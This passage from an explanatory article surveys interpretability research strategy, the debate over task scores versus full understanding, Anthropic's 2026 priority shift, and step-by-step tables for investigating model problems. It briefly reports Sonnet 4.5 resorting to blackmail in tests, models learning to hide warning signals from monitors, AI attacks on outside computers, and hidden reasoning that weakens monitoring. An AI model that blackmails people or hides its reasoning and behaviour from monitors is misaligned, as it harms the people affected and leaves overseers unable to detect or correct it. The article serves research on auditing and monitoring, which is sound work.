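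Critics think that task scores can displace understanding. Suppose a project reveals how a model represents its users but loses to a well-written prompt on the chosen task. A team that continues only projects with winning scores will drop it, even if the knowledge would have helped with a later problem. Interpretability methods are slower and more expensive than prompting, so they may usually lose when judged on short-term scores. Nanda's team accept part of this criticism, and warn that a lie detector could get a perfect score by catching only models that write "I should lie now".

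The work on Sonnet 4.5 gives the critics some support, because it began with curiosity about what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Several directions stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't change how often it resorted to blackmail. A team that had taken on the obvious task of removing those mentions could have stopped after finding one of these directions. Lindsey finds tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research. Nanda's team reply that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement about what to pursue and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to find.

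Leo Gao defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares behavioural experiments to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know about. He also argues that knowing why a safety method works gives some warning of when it will stop working on future systems. Olah's earlier case for bottom-up work rested on a similar hope. Gao thinks ambitious work does get feedback, because researchers can measure how much of a model's performance an explanation preserves, though he says every existing method scores zero on the strictest such measures.

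One reply to Gao was that no one can keep every detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question perfectly requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the goal is only to give more reliable answers than other methods, it isn't clear how it differs from the pragmatic goal. Another reader defended Gao, arguing that pragmatic tools are limited because developers who train models against a warning signal also teach them to hide it.

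*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes the compromise of training an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of a network's internals, such as predicting the results of interventions. The assistant has to pass its information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. Its training would reward something close to what the CHIVE test measured.

A year after the DeepMind announcement, Anthropic's team described a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studies of how models think at different levels of detail. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning activations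 into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, but they aren't reliable enough to be its main defence.

Lindsey gives two practical reasons for the change. First, investigators need to explain real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on outside computers. Second, models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which Claude Mythos 5.2 does much more than earlier Claude models. This also limits the DeepMind team's advice to start by reading a model's reasoning, which worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the confusion was visible in its written reasoning.

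Two leading teams have therefore moved towards work that brings benefits sooner. They set these priorities under time pressure, and their choice doesn't show that full understanding is impossible.

### Where to start, and what each step costs

An investigator who already suspects a specific problem, such as a chatbot giving worse medical advice to people who write informally, can skip discovery. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive, and many investigations can stop after the second.

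| Step | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the suspected cause, a rival cause, and a result that would tell them apart | None | Thinking time |
| Edit inputs so that the two causes predict different outputs | Permission to query the model | About $1 to $2 for an automated investigation like CHIVE's |
| If no edit can separate them, find a direction for the concept from contrasting examples | The model's activations | One pair of prompts up to a few dozen examples, plus controls |
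| Add, remove or swap that direction and measure the output | The ability to change activations | Little computing for a small model, more for a large one |
| Repeat the deciding test on new inputs | The same as for that test | Another round of runs |

For the medical chatbot, the rival cause might be that informal messages leave out symptoms. The investigator would describe the same symptoms in formal and informal styles and compare the advice. It would be worth examining the model's internals only if the style can't be changed without changing the medical content.

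Without a named worry, the investigator has to find candidates first, and should set aside some of the inputs before looking at anything.

| Step | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve inputs for confirmation and set a time limit | None | Two weeks is the DeepMind team's target |
| Have a language model read many outputs and flag oddities | Permission to query the model | Depends on how many outputs it reads |
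| For an image classifier, generate counterfactual images and summarise the differences | Usually the classifier's gradients | A suitable generator, and possibly training one |
| Ask specialists and a language model to guess causes | None | A few model calls and some of the specialists' time |
| Read the internals with tools that already exist | The model's weights | Low for single neurons, about 500 tokens per activation for an NLA |
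| Train a new SAE or NLA | Weights and a lot of computing power | More than a day on 16 high-end processors for the Gemma-3-27B NLA |
| Correct for the number of candidates and check the survivors on the reserved inputs | The same as for the search | Small compared with the search |

Any candidate that survives becomes a named worry, and the investigator can take it through the first table.

Existing tools have made the fifth step easier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained NLAs for popular open models. Individual neurons need no extra training, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that carefully chosen neurons usually detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. These neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.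 People outside the company that runs a closed model can't use any of these tools on it, but they can still edit prompts and count the answers, and can try the prompting tools that did best in AuditBench if the company's interface allows them.
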